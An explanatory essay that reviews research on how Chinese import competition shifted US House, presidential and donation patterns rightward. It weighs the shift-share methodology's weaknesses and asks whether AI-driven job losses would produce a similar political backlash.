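# The China shock, political polarization and the forecast of a backlash to AI

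## What was the China shock, and how did the study measure its effect on politics?

The China shock is the rapid growth of Chinese imports into the United States, steepest after China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001, and the loss of American factory jobs it caused. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) examined whether the shock also helped push American politics away from the center between 2000 and 2016. The study now comes up in debates about artificial intelligence because some people expect AI to cause another sudden loss of jobs, and few studies have tried to measure how such a loss changes votes.

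### The shock

Between 2000 and 2010 China's share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% to 15.1%, mostly because of changes inside China. The government dismantled much of central planning and lowered trade barriers, and Chinese factories became far more productive. China's manufacturing exports grew 11.5 percentage points a year faster than the world's during that decade, but only 2.8 points a year faster over the next six years. Autor and colleagues therefore date the shock to 2002–2010 in most of their work, and look for political effects both during and after those years.

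The job losses were modest for the country as a whole. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*, an essay from the Washington research organization Equitable Growth, puts them at 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, about a quarter of the sector's total decline. But the losses fell heavily on places that made goods such as textiles, furniture and home electronics. By 2019, a place had lost about one in seven of its manufacturing jobs for each standard deviation of exposure to the shock.

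Few of the affected workers moved away or changed industry, although economists had expected them to. According to Equitable Growth, most stayed in manufacturing until they retired, with slower growth in pay, while others stopped working. They also became less likely to leave town than similar workers elsewhere. By 2013, job growth outside manufacturing had made up for the factory losses in these places. But the new jobs were mostly low-paid service jobs, and they went largely to young adults and immigrants who had not worked there before, rather than to the older factory workers.

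This unevenness makes the shock useful to researchers, because if an economic change reaches everyone at once, there are no unaffected voters to compare with the affected ones. AI's effects may not be as uneven.

### Measuring exposure

The study starts from the commuting zone, a cluster of neighboring counties that forms one local labor market. For each zone $j$, Autor and colleagues calculated trade exposure as follows:

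$$\text{exposure}_j = \sum_k \frac{L_{jk}}{L_j} \times \Delta IP_k, \qquad \Delta IP_k = \frac{\Delta M_k}{Y_k + M_k - X_k}$$

$L_{jk}$ is the number of jobs in industry $k$ in the zone in 2000, and $L_j$ is the number of all jobs there. $\Delta IP_k$ is the national growth of import penetration, which is imports from China as a share of US spending on the industry's products. This growth is calculated by dividing the increase in US imports from China by US spending in 1991, near the start of China's export boom. Spending is domestic shipments plus imports minus exports. The formula multiplies each industry's share of local jobs by the growth of import penetration in that industry, then adds up the results.

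In a hypothetical zone, 3% of jobs are in furniture, where import penetration rises by 20 percentage points, and 1% are in toys, where it rises by 40 points. No other local industry faces Chinese competition. Furniture contributes 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 and toys contribute 0.01 × 40 = 0.4, so the zone's exposure is 1.0 percentage point. The number looks small because even in a factory town most people work in shops, schools, hospitals and other places that do not compete with imports.

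The actual average for 2002 to 2010 was 0.71 points, so the invented zone is somewhat worse hit than average. Among House districts, a more-exposed district (at the 75th percentile) had 0.49 points more exposure than a less-exposed one (at the 25th). Autor and colleagues use this gap to express the size of their results. If an outcome rises by 10 for each point of exposure, they report a difference of 4.9 between the two districts.

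Two zones can differ in exposure because one has more factories, or because their factories make different things. The main estimates hold the share of local jobs in manufacturing constant, so they mostly compare places with similar amounts of factory work but different products. Otherwise, a general political trend in manufacturing areas could look like an effect of Chinese competition.

Another problem is that imports can rise for reasons unrelated to China. If Americans start buying more furniture, imports of Chinese furniture go up, and so do jobs in American furniture factories. A simple comparison would then understate the harm from Chinese competition.

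To get around this, Autor and colleagues used an instrument, a variable that isolates the part of a cause that does not depend on local conditions or on the outcome. They chose the growth of Chinese imports in eight other rich countries: Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland. If Chinese sofas become cheaper, for example, they should sell in both Germany and the United States, but a new American fashion for sofas should not affect what Germans buy from China. The instrument also uses each zone's mix of jobs from ten years earlier, before the shock could have altered it.

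The study first predicts each zone's exposure from the eight-country figures. It then relates political change to that predicted exposure, controlling for region, the kinds of jobs people did, the local population's age, race and education, and how the area voted for president in the 1990s.

The import patterns are fairly consistent with the cause being in China. In all eight countries, imports from China grew in at least 343 of 397 manufacturing industries, and the correlation with the American pattern ranged from 0.55 for Switzerland to 0.96 for Australia. But a change in demand common to all rich countries would produce much the same pattern, and the instrument cannot filter it out.

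### From labor markets to House districts

Voters elect House members by district, and district borders often cut across commuting zones. Autor and colleagues therefore divided the mainland United States into 3,772 cells, each the overlap of one county with one district. The cells cover 432 of the 435 House districts; the other three are in Alaska and Hawaii, where commuting zones are hard to define.

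Rowan County in North Carolina, for example, belongs to the Charlotte commuting zone, but parts of it lay in the 5th, 8th and 12th districts, so it provides three cells. All three have the Charlotte zone's trade exposure, and each has the election results of its own district. Each cell's weight is proportional to its share of its district's voting-age population, so every district has the same total weight. Many cells share a zone or a representative, so the number of cells overstates the amount of evidence.

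Redistricting was harder to handle, because new borders can give people a representative from another party without anyone changing their mind. Only four states changed district borders between 2002 and 2010, but after the 2010 census 425 of the 432 districts changed. In the elections that followed redrawing, 15.7% of redrawn districts switched party, compared with 3.8% of the others.

For outcomes after 2010, the economists used census blocks to trace where the residents of each old cell ended up on the new map. They left out any two-year period in which a district's borders changed. For most districts, the measured change from 2002 to 2016 is therefore the change from 2002 to 2010 plus the change from 2012 to 2016. It excludes any change in voting between 2010 and 2012, which seems a reasonable compromise.

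Party labels don't show when a conservative replaces a centrist of the same party, so the study also used CF (campaign finance) scores to distinguish moderates from hard-liners. The political scientist Adam Bonica developed these scores from records of donations above $200. His method assumes that donors prefer candidates whose views are close to their own, and it finds the left-right positions that best fit the pattern of who gave to whom. The National Rifle Association and the National Right to Life committee fund similar candidates, so their scores are close together on the right. The Service Employees International Union funds a very different set of candidates and scores on the left. The beer wholesalers' association gives to both sides and scores in between.

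Bonica's basic scores give a politician one position for a whole career, so they can't show change over time. Autor and colleagues instead kept each donor's score fixed and recalculated each politician's score at every election as the average score of the politician's donors in that election, weighted by how much each gave. On this scale, the average Republican House winner moved from 0.40 in 1992 to 0.60 in 2016, and the average Democrat from −0.23 to −0.39. They then split each party at its 2002 median into liberal and moderate Democrats, and moderate and conservative Republicans.

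A CF score is based on who pays for a campaign, not on what the winner does in office. Even so, for the House elected in 2002, the scores have a correlation of 0.92 with DW-Nominate, the standard measure based on votes in Congress. Changes in the two measures between 2002 and 2010 have a lower correlation, 0.66. But the estimates for those years are similar with either measure, which is better evidence than the correlations that the choice of measure matters little.

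### The main objection to the method

The measure of trade exposure uses a shift-share design, which combines national changes by industry (the shifts) with each place's mix of industries (the shares). This design can give misleading results because the shares are not random. Towns that make furniture differ from towns that make aircraft in education, region and history, any of which might affect how people vote.

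Park (2025), in *Shift-Share Designs in Political Science*, describes two ways to defend a design of this kind, and a researcher needs only one of them to hold. The first is to argue that the local shares are unrelated to other causes of political change, once the controls are in place. The second is to accept that the shares may be related to such causes but argue that the national shifts are not. On the second view, whether China's exports surged in furniture or in some other product is close to chance as far as American politics is concerned. The differences between furniture towns, toy towns and other places should then roughly cancel out if there are many industries, none dominates, and their shocks are mostly independent of one another.

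Park was a political scientist at Stanford who died in December 2025, and his advisers posted his unfinished manuscript in 2026. He places the US study under the argument from shifts, because its instrument is meant to capture events in China. Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel examined the same argument for jobs in *Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs* (2018), where they reanalyzed the original China shock research on manufacturing employment by treating the industry shocks as the source of random variation. The argument also seems plausible for the voting study, with its 397 narrow industries, but it is still an assumption that the controls do not prove.

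Even if the estimates are right on average, they may be less certain than they look. Adão, Kolesár and Morales (2018) showed this in *Shift-Share Designs* with a placebo test. They took real changes in jobs and wages in 722 commuting zones, along with the zones' real industry shares, and combined the shares with 30,000 sets of randomly generated industry shocks. Because the shocks were invented, they had no effect, and a sound test at the 5% level should have reported one in about 5% of the samples. Common methods reported one in up to 55%.

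The reason is that places with similar industries share more than their exposure to China. Two furniture towns a thousand miles apart will both suffer if the price of lumber jumps or a new machine replaces upholsterers. Ordinary standard errors treat the two towns as separate evidence, or at best group each with its neighbors. Adão and colleagues proposed standard errors that in effect group places by industry. When they applied these to the China shock's effect on local labor markets, the confidence intervals widened by 23% to 66%, but the effects remained statistically significant.

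That is a good reply for jobs, but it does not settle the matter for votes, where the original estimates are less precise. Autor and colleagues grouped their observations by commuting zone and congressional district, which does not account for links between distant places with similar industries. Their estimated effect on the chance that a district elects a Republican is 2.00 times its standard error, only just above the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. If the standard error grew by 23%, the ratio would fall to about 1.6, and if it grew by 66%, to about 1.2. The right correction for votes could be smaller or larger than the one for jobs, so these ratios are only a rough guide.

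Park re-tested a voting study by Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig, which had found that western European regions more exposed to Chinese imports moved toward nationalist parties. Park rebuilt the 2001 to 2007 part of their data and added controls for average differences in import growth between countries, industries and years. The effect was no longer statistically significant.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because with the new controls the instrument barely predicted exposure to imports. The F-statistic, which measures how well it does so, fell to 1.82 in one version and 0.13 in another. A common rule of thumb is that it should be at least 10, and in the US study's House estimates it is about 29. An instrument that weak cannot show whether imports mattered. Park described the lesson as one about correct procedure, not a reversal of the original findings.

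The result also does not carry over directly to the United States. The European data had 14 broad industries, compared with 397 in the American data, and certain industries were so small in some of the European countries that the import figures fluctuated widely. No one appears to have published a re-test of the US voting results with the corrected standard errors.

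## What did the study find, and what do its critics dispute?

In the study's published results, places hit by Chinese imports moved mostly to the right. Cable news viewing, House seats and the presidential vote all shifted that way, and liberal Democrats did not gain House seats in exposed districts overall. Only campaign donations grew at both political extremes. People often summarize the study as showing a broader move to both extremes. For example, *Relative exposure to negative economic shocks, racial animus, and voting* (Jones, Owen and Sung, 2024) describes a shock that removed moderates and helped the more extreme candidates of either party, depending on local partisanship. A 2016 draft of the study did report something like this.

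### The main results

The table gives the difference between a more-exposed and a less-exposed district for each outcome that Autor and colleagues studied. Between 2002 and 2010, for example, the chance of electing a Republican rose by 11.8 percentage points more in the more-exposed district (24.08 × 0.49 = 11.8). The t-value is the estimate divided by its standard error, and an estimate is usually considered statistically significant if its t-value is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

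| Outcome | Period | More-exposed compared with less-exposed | t-value | Type of shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News share of cable news viewing | 2004–2012 | about +5 points | 2.00 | Rightward |
| Donations from left-wing donors | 2002–2010 | +35% | 2.29 | Polarized |
| Donations from right-wing donors | 2002–2010 | +23% | 1.70 | Polarized |
| Donations from moderate donors | 2002–2010 | no clear change | 1.20 | – |
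| Voter turnout | 2002–2010 | +2.6 points | 2.72 | – |
| Republican share of the House vote | 2002–2010 | −0.5 points | −0.18 | None |
| Chance of electing a Republican | 2002–2010 | +11.8 points | 2.00 | Rightward |
| Chance of electing a conservative Republican | 2002–2016 | +13.2 points | 1.72 | Rightward |
| Republican share of the presidential vote | 2000–2008 | +0.9 points | 1.87 | Rightward |

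The presidential row compares counties and uses exposure from 2000 to 2008, when the gap was 0.58 points instead of 0.49.

In exposed places, Fox News gained at the expense of MSNBC (about three-fifths of the gain) and CNN (two-fifths), but people did not watch more cable news in total. Most of this shift had happened by 2008.

The main evidence for polarization is the increase in donations, which was larger and statistically stronger for left-wing donors. By 2016 they were giving an extra 55% (t = 2.59), compared with an extra 26% from right-wing donors (t = 1.39). These totals include money from unions, companies and pressure groups, which gave about half of all contributions. Some of the increase may therefore reflect organizations funding close races rather than a change in what local people believed. Autor and colleagues have no preferred explanation for why donations polarized while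 news viewing moved only to the right.

### More seats without more votes

Republicans won more seats in exposed districts even though their share of the House vote there hardly changed. This is possible because a shift in votes is more likely to change the winner in a close district than in a safe one. For example, the party keeps a safe seat if its candidate falls from 70% to 64%, but gains a seat if its candidate in another district rises from 48% to 52%.

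Autor and colleagues found signs of this pattern. Gains in competitive districts added about 3.0 points to the average Republican vote share, while losses in safe Republican districts subtracted about 3.1 points. Neither figure is statistically significant. The result also follows partly from how they sorted the districts. They called a district safe only if one party won at least 55% of the vote in every election from 2002 to 2010, so any district that changed hands counted as competitive. A separate check is more convincing. It found that exposure made narrow Republican wins more likely and wins by more than 20 points less likely.

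Oddly, exposure made almost no difference to which party won until the 2010 midterm election, when the 11.8-point effect appeared. That election brought many members of the Tea Party, a conservative movement within the Republican Party, into Congress. The 2012 estimate is identical to the 2010 estimate only because the method leaves out the change between those years in nearly every district. By 2016 the effect had grown slightly, to about 13.3 points.

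Nearly all of the House effect comes from the 2010 election, two years after the financial crisis. If the recession hit the same places harder for reasons unrelated to China, the estimate could include some of the recession's effect. In the 2016 draft, Autor and colleagues compared the trade shock with the collapse in house prices and with general changes in labor demand. The trade shock had considerably stronger effects than labor demand did. Falling house prices also favored conservatives over moderates, but only in districts that Republicans already held. These comparisons support their case but do not explain why voters waited until 2010. The shifts in news viewing and donations had appeared by 2008, which suggests that discontent came first and that a different kind of Republican candidate later benefited from it.

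Moderate Democrats lost the most because seats moved from Democrats to Republicans and, within each party, moderates did worse than their more extreme colleagues. Between 2002 and 2016, the chance that a moderate Democrat held the seat fell by about 11.3 percentage points more in more-exposed districts than in less-exposed ones. The corresponding losses were 1.2 points for liberal Democrats and 0.7 for moderate Republicans. None of these three estimates is statistically significant on its own.

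### Differences by race

The movement toward both extremes does appear when Autor and colleagues divide counties by race. Where most voting-age residents were non-Hispanic whites, exposure helped conservative Republicans. In the other counties it helped liberal Democrats, whose chance of winning rose by 21.5 points between 2002 and 2016 (t = 2.74). Moderate Democrats' chance fell by almost as much, 21.1 points, so the party gained no seats. In majority-white counties, by contrast, conservative Republicans often took seats from Democrats.

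Autor and colleagues warn that splitting the data this way raises the risk of false positives, or apparent effects that are really chance. The warning matters most for the finding about liberal Democrats, because the counties without a white majority make up the equivalent of only 62 of the 432 districts. Autor and colleagues defend the split by citing Pew Research Center surveys. Between 2004 and 2015, the share of white respondents with conservative views rose from 22% to 35%, while the share of other respondents with liberal views rose from 37% to 44%. Still, because the election results are for places, they cannot show how white and minority voters within the same county responded.

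### Would a smaller shock have elected Clinton?

The effect on presidential voting was small but lasting. By 2016, the Republican vote share had risen by about 1.0 percentage point more in a more-exposed county than in a less-exposed one (t = 1.90). The economists used elections in which no sitting president was running because incumbents tend to have an advantage.

Even an effect of this size can matter in a close election. Autor and colleagues calculated that if the China shock had been half as large between 2000 and 2014, Hillary Clinton would have won Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan in 2016, and therefore the presidency.

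They call this a restrictive scenario. It assumes that the shock affected the election only through the local Republican vote share, with everything else unchanged. But the shock had already changed who sat in the House, and those members may have influenced the 2016 race in other ways. The calculation also treats an imprecise estimate as if it were exact. The states were so close that many other small influences could also have decided the result.

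### Why would a trade shock move voters to the right?

Autor and colleagues offer two explanations, one of which is competition for public resources. The shock increased the use of government benefits while reducing local tax revenue. If white voters thought conservative Republicans would favor them, and minority voters thought liberal Democrats would favor them, the same shock could push the two groups in opposite political directions.

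The other explanation is that hardship strengthens group identity. In a model by Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, an economic shock makes people identify more closely with a group such as the white working class and want protection from trade. Nicola Gennaioli and Guido Tabellini describe how voters might come to see politics as a conflict between nationalists and cosmopolitans rather than between classes. People who lose from trade may then want tariffs but less redistribution, which could explain why they do not turn to the left. Politicians can encourage this change by campaigning on divisive issues.

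The study cannot separate these explanations. The identity models, however, predict growing support for protectionism, which the resource explanation doesn't address. James Feigenbaum and Andrew Hall found that House members from exposed districts did vote for more protectionist trade bills, whichever party held the seat.

Work by Jones and colleagues also favors a group-based explanation. They measured how much more exposed white workers were than Black workers in the same area. Suppose textile imports rise by 40%, and 60% of a county's white workers but only 10% of its Black workers make textiles. White exposure is then 0.24 and Black exposure 0.04, a gap of 0.20. In a county where 60% of both groups make textiles, white workers are just as exposed but there is no gap. They found that the gap predicted Republican gains in presidential elections between 2008 and 2020, even after they controlled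 for overall exposure. It also predicted more anti-Black prejudice. This supports the identity explanation, but a group that becomes worse off relative to another may also worry about its share of public money.

Changes in the local workforce may have added to the tension. According to Equitable Growth, the large inflows of immigrants and US-born Hispanic workers into exposed areas came after 2010. The House results changed at roughly the same time, though the timing alone does not prove a connection.

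### Did exposed voters first turn to the Democrats?

*Did Trade Liberalization with China Influence US Elections?* (Che, Lu and colleagues, 2021) found that exposed counties initially moved toward the Democrats. Until 2000, Congress could refuse each year to extend the low US tariffs on Chinese goods, which would have raised the average rate from about 4% to 34%. A law passed that year made the low rates permanent. The paper measured each county's exposure by how much tariffs in its industries could have risen without the law.

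Compared with the 1990s, the Democratic share of the House vote in the decade after the law rose by 2.2 points more in counties at the 75th percentile of this measure than in those at the 25th. Democrats in Congress were more likely than Republicans to vote for trade restrictions at the time, so Che and colleagues think voters were choosing the party that offered more protection. The Democratic advantage peaked in 2008 and had disappeared by 2016, when Republicans were at least as opposed to trade. The estimate of the later decline is imprecise, and the original gain is not statistically significant without controls for county characteristics.

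Both teams consider their House results compatible. Autor and colleagues also found a slight Democratic gain in vote share, and their finding about Republicans concerns seats. Che and colleagues add that the 2020 study could not detect the initial shift toward Democrats because it has no data from the 1990s.

That difference affects how to read the Republican gains. About two-thirds of the fall in factory jobs from 2000 to the Great Recession happened between the November 2000 and November 2002 elections, but the 2020 study measures House results only from 2002 onward. If exposed voters had already moved toward Democrats by then, some of the later Republican gain may have come from those voters moving back.

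The presidential results are harder to reconcile. An earlier version of the paper by Che and colleagues found that exposure hurt Republican presidential candidates. Autor and colleagues replied that this version covered an earlier period, mixed elections with and without an incumbent, and reported only one estimate from a very demanding model. The 2021 version found no significant effect on presidential voting or turnout.

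### How firm are the results?

Several important results are close to the threshold for statistical significance. For the chance of electing a Republican, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 23 points, so the data are consistent with either a negligible effect or a very large one. When the economists use donor-based scores, the estimate for conservative Republicans is not significant at the 5% level in any period. The t-values for these results also do not include the correction for distant places with similar industries, which could lower them further.

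The size of the effect also depends on the choice of controls. In the online appendix, Autor and colleagues report that the 11.8-point effect is only 2.7 points without controls. It rises to 7.1 when they account for local industries and occupations, and to 11.7 when they also account for region. Adding demographics and past presidential votes makes little further difference. There are good reasons to control for industry and region, since factory towns and regions were already changing in different ways, but a reader who doubts those controls has reason to doubt the result.

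But when Autor and colleagues rank politicians by their votes in Congress instead of their donors, conservative Republicans gain 17.5 points between 2002 and 2010, with a t-value of about 2.7. News viewing and presidential voting moved in the same direction. These results support one another, though less than results from separate studies would, because they all use the same shock and many of the same places.

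The authors became more cautious between 2016 and 2020, and their later wording fits the numbers better. In 2016 Autor and colleagues wrote of "strong evidence" that exposed districts had removed moderates from office. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2019) wrote that they "detect an ideological realignment". By 2020 they were describing "strong though not definitive evidence" of a realignment, and they labeled each outcome as either a rightward or a polarized shift.

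### Hardship or status?

The political scientist Diana Mutz argued in an April 2018 article that status threat, not economic hardship, explained the 2016 presidential vote. Status threat is the feeling among members of a dominant group, such as white Americans, that their group is losing its position. According to Jones and colleagues, Mutz found that changes in status threat between 2012 and 2016 were more closely linked to Republican support than changes in people's own finances were.

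The sociologist Stephen Morgan reanalyzed Mutz's data in *Status Threat, Material Interests, and the 2016 Presidential Vote* (2018). He concluded that her cross-sectional data, which compare different people at one point in time, cannot show whether status threat or material interests mattered more. Mutz defended the data and analysis in *Response to Morgan* (2018). Part of the disagreement is about definitions. The political scientist Morris Fiorina wrote in an essay for the Hoover Institution that one researcher may call a variable cultural while another calls it economic.

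Mutz could be right about individuals without contradicting the China shock study, which compares places. Someone who kept a good job could still react to closed factories and empty shops nearby. Status threat could also be one of the ways an economic shock affects votes, as the identity explanation suggests. If so, the income a voter lost may be a poor predictor of how that voter reacts.

Another objection is that economic insecurity explains only a modest part of populist voting, even if its effect is real. The study's own figures support this. Between 2000 and 2016, counties' changes in Republican presidential vote share had a standard deviation of about 10 points, but differed by 1 point between more-exposed and less-exposed counties. Much of the polarization in Congress also came before the main shock. By 2002, on the donor-based scale, House Democrats had made nearly all of their 1992–2016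 move to the left, and Republicans half of their move to the right. Autor and colleagues themselves reject the idea that the China shock was the fundamental cause of polarization.

### Elections after 2016

The authors said in 2020 that they needed more years of data to tell whether the shifts would last. Jones and colleagues' results for presidential elections through 2020 suggest that the link between the shock and Republican voting grew stronger, at least where white workers were more exposed than Black workers.

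Autor, Beck and colleagues (2026), in *Help for the Heartland?*, examined the tariffs that the United States and China imposed on each other's goods in 2018 and 2019. The US tariffs had no measurable effect on local employment through 2023, but they raised Donald Trump's share of the vote in 2020 and 2024 by about 0.8 points in an average area. Together, the tariffs, China's retaliation and farm subsidies gained Republicans 1.07 points in areas with above-median exposure to the China shock, compared with 0.46 elsewhere. The economists think voters were rewarding Trump for confronting China.

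Industries in those areas also received more than twice as much tariff protection, which could account for the whole difference in gains. The larger gain therefore does not prove that voters there cared more about tariffs. Other researchers found that Republicans lost votes in the 2018 midterms because of foreign retaliation in the trade war. These later studies suggest that trade with China still affected presidential voting in 2020 and 2024, but neither re-estimates the House results for elections after 2016.

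## Would job losses from AI move voters in the same way?

Several writers now use the China shock to predict the politics of AI. The Stimson Center's *AI and Jobs* (2025), an essay from a Washington research organization, warns that white-collar job losses will feed populism unless the United States prepares better than it did for Chinese imports. Roll Call's *Being proactive on AI can head off mistakes of globalization* (2025), an opinion column, raises the prospect of a populism far larger than MAGA. The political scientist Andrew Hall, who has studied how the China shock changed votes in Congress, makes a more careful case in Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026). He expects voters to be furious at being shut out of a booming economy if the AI companies' forecasts come true.

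Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. AI removes many jobs, and does so quickly.
2. The losses last, because displaced workers do not find comparable work.
3. Voters notice the losses and blame someone for them.
4. Politicians away from the center gain from that blame.

The forecast fails if any of them is false. For the China shock, the first two are well documented, but the evidence for the fourth comes from the imprecise election estimates described above.

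### How many jobs, and how fast?

The first premise is still a prediction. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. According to Hall, economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expect much lower unemployment, at around 5%, or 6% in 2030 if AI advances rapidly.

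Actual job losses from AI were small in early 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas had linked about 55,000 layoffs in 2025 to AI, and that the count was rising faster in 2026. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI versus the China Shock* (2026) cites estimates of 1 to 2 million total jobs lost to the China shock. Some of the layoffs linked to AI came from technology companies that wanted cash for data centers, not from software taking over the work.

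Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, accepts the parallel with China and finds it reassuring. In an article by Rogelberg (2026), *‘The gains will be substantial’*, Slok points out that national unemployment stayed low after China joined the WTO and that cheap Chinese parts made American manufacturers more productive. But this offers little reassurance about politics, because places exposed to Chinese competition had begun to shift politically by 2008, before unemployment was high everywhere. House seats changed only in 2010, though, so a general slump may help turn local discontent into a change of representative.

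### Does the harm have to be concentrated?

The conclusion of the 2020 study gives a reason to doubt the analogy. Autor and colleagues suggest that trade had its political effect because the harm fell heavily on particular people and places. Factory jobs had paid unusually well for men without much education, and the towns that lost them had specialized in labor-intensive goods. Technological change, by contrast, had affected both factory towns and rich cities full of professionals. The economists think the concentration of harm from trade made it easier to see, and that an "identifiable set of voters" then reacted strongly at the polls.

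The study did not test this interpretation of its results. Autor and colleagues examined only one shock, comparing places it hit hard with places it hit lightly. To show that concentration mattered, they would have needed a second shock of similar size that was spread evenly. Even then, their method could not have measured that shock's political effect, because it needs less-affected places for comparison.

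Autor has since applied the argument to AI. In an interview with Gardels, *How The ‘AI Job Shock’ Will Differ From The ‘China Trade Shock’*, he named three differences, the first of which is geography. The United States has already lost millions of clerical jobs, he said, but nobody talks about a clerical shock: "There is no clerical capital of America to see it disappear." This is a problem for the third premise, because technology eliminated many jobs without causing a recognizable backlash. But computers displaced clerks over decades, and Autor agrees that AI, like the China shock, could bring a big change quickly. He told Mounk, in *David Autor on the Scars That Money Can’t Heal*, that a labor market can absorb a change of 10 percentage points over ten years far more easily than the same change overnight. The clerical precedent is therefore useful only if AI spreads slowly.

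The second difference is that Chinese competition eliminated whole industries at once, while Autor expects AI to change the tasks within jobs. An employer who still needs accountants, but for different work, may keep the ones already there, which makes lasting losses less likely. But AI could also make it harder for people who do lose their jobs to find similar work. A well-paid worker at a failing toy company could look for a job at a firm that did not compete with China, while a displaced accountant may find that every other employer has bought the same software.

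The third difference is that many firms will gain from AI. Chinese competition suddenly pushed prices below American manufacturers' costs, so owners and workers both had reason to want protection. With AI, an employer can profit from the same change that eliminates its workers' jobs. Workers would then lose an ally in lobbying, which might weaken a political response, but they would also have a more visible opponent. Hall worries about this combination of rising profits and disappearing jobs.

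Autor still expects AI to displace workers, and he told Mounk that his biggest concern is democracy. He worries that if human work lost much of its value, most people would depend on public money and their fellow citizens would not see them as contributors. He does not think this is the most likely outcome, but he considers it plausible enough to take seriously.

### Comparing the workers and the places

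In June 2026 the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organization, published the most detailed comparison of the two shocks so far. Its economists measured how much Chinese imports grew between 1991 and 2007 as a share of each industry's output, and assigned each worker the figure for their industry. By this measure, 82% of workers had no exposure. About 5%, or 6 million people, worked in industries where the increase was at least 15 percentage points. The increase was 70 points in toys and sporting goods and 77 in footwear.

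For AI, the economists used ratings by Tyna Eloundou and co-authors, who had asked human experts and an early version of GPT-4 whether AI could cut the time for a task by at least half. An occupation's AI exposure is the share of its tasks that meet this standard. Nobody knows what share puts a job in danger, so the economists tried several cutoffs. Less than 1% of workers count as highly exposed if the cutoff is 90% of tasks, compared with 27% if it is half.

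Whatever the cutoff, the workers counted as exposed to AI differ from those who were highly exposed to Chinese imports. Most of the China group had no education beyond high school, and 6% had an advanced degree. In the broadest AI group, most have at least a bachelor's degree and 18% have an advanced one. About a third of the China group were among the top third of earners, compared with 43% of the broadest AI group and nearly two-thirds of the narrowest.

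The places most exposed to AI differ even more from those most exposed to Chinese imports. The ten commuting zones most exposed to Chinese imports had 5.8 times the average exposure, while the ten most exposed to AI have only 1.2 times the average. The most AI-exposed places also have unusually well-educated populations, and such places have tended to recover faster from economic shocks.

The economists conclude, with good evidence, that AI should do less lasting damage than the China shock. Over 16 years, low-wage workers in the industries hit hardest by Chinese imports earned less than similar workers elsewhere, by the equivalent of 1.2 years of their starting pay. The best-paid third lost essentially nothing, because they left those industries in time and found other good jobs.

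The comparison has three limits. The AI ratings describe an early GPT-4, and later systems can do much more, so the exposed group may now be larger and include a smaller share of graduates. Exposure is also not the same as job loss, so both the number and the location of losses could differ from what the ratings suggest. If AI replaced mainly programmers, the losses would cluster in a few metropolitan areas even though exposure is nearly even. Finally, the economists studied economic harm, not votes. A lawyer who finds a new job at lower pay may still be angry when voting, even if the earnings data count the move as a successful adjustment.

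A newer measure reduces the first problem. *The political geography of AI exposure* (Muro, Jones and Methkupally, 2026) uses records of what people actually do with Anthropic's Claude models, and gives more weight to uses where the model does the whole task. Exposure again varies fairly little between states. The least exposed states score 10% to 11%, while Massachusetts, New York and California are among those at 13% to 17%.

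Muro and colleagues also found that 62 of the 100 most exposed counties voted Democratic in 2024, and that these 62 hold three-quarters of the group's population. They stress that this is only a correlation, which comes from where office workers live. It still matters for the fourth premise, because the China shock changed House seats mainly in competitive districts. Anger in Manhattan or San Francisco would change few general elections, though it could change who wins Democratic primaries. But two swing states, Arizona and Georgia, are among the 15 most exposed states.

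### Can scattered losses still move votes?

AI could, however, be much bigger and faster than the China shock, a possibility the Economic Innovation Group also considers. Replacing someone who works on a laptop might take no more than installing an AI agent, and the broadest group exposed to AI is more than five times the size of the group exposed to the China shock. The organization's economists think the worst case is unlikely, because data centers take years to build and the Federal Reserve can do more about a national slump than about a slump in a few towns. But they concede that if AI did upend the labor market overnight, comparisons with the China shock would be pointless. Their reassurance therefore applies only to a moderate AI shock, and Amodei predicts a larger one.

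The other reply is that people can change their vote without losing a job themselves. Hall cites the economist George Stigler, who observed in 1973 that economic downturns shift far more votes than the people directly affected could account for. Stephen Ansolabehere, Marc Meredith and Erik Snowberg later proposed that this happens because voters judge the national economy by what is happening to people like themselves, such as neighbors, friends and others of similar background. A nurse with a secure job, for example, might change her vote because her son cannot find his first office job.

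How much this strengthens the analogy depends on how people react to different numbers of layoffs. Suppose 2% of workers lose their jobs and every voter knows 100 workers. If the losses are spread evenly, every voter knows two people who were laid off. If they all fall in a tenth of the country, voters there know 20 and voters elsewhere know none. If each additional layoff has the same effect on a voter, the total effect nationwide is the same in both cases. Concentration increases the total only if 20 layoffs affect a voter more than ten times as much as two, for instance because shops close and the town starts to empty. Autor's clerical example suggests that something like this does happen, but it is only one example.

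This reply has another gap. The research on peers explains why voters turn against the party in power when the economy is bad for people around them, which supports the third premise. But it does not show that voters move away from the center, since they can punish an incumbent by replacing one moderate with another.

### Did robots move votes?

Industrial robots offer a better precedent than clerical software because researchers have measured their effect on elections. In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) examined whether robots helped Donald Trump in 2016. They used the same kind of shift-share design as the China shock study, but measured growth in robots per worker between 2011 and 2015 instead of growth in imports. They compared each commuting zone's exposure with the change in its Republican presidential vote from 2012 to 2016.

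In Frey and colleagues' raw data, the Republican share rose by 1.33 points more in a county at the 75th percentile of robot exposure than in one at the 25th. Their preferred estimate, which controls for demographics, manufacturing, Chinese imports and differences between states, is a gap of about 0.9 points, close to the 1.0 point that Autor and colleagues found for trade between 2000 and 2016. Frey and colleagues also calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin if robot use had barely grown in the preceding years. This calculation and the similar one for the China shock both treat an uncertain estimate as exact, even though the three states were very close.

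The causal claim about robots and votes is weaker than the one about trade. The preferred instrument uses each area's mix of jobs in 1980, but still relies on American robot purchases. Other changes at American carmakers in those years, for example, could have affected both the purchases and the votes. A second instrument, based on robot use in ten European countries, should avoid this problem, but with the full set of controls it barely predicted American robot use (its F-statistic was 1.0), and the estimate became too imprecise to be informative.

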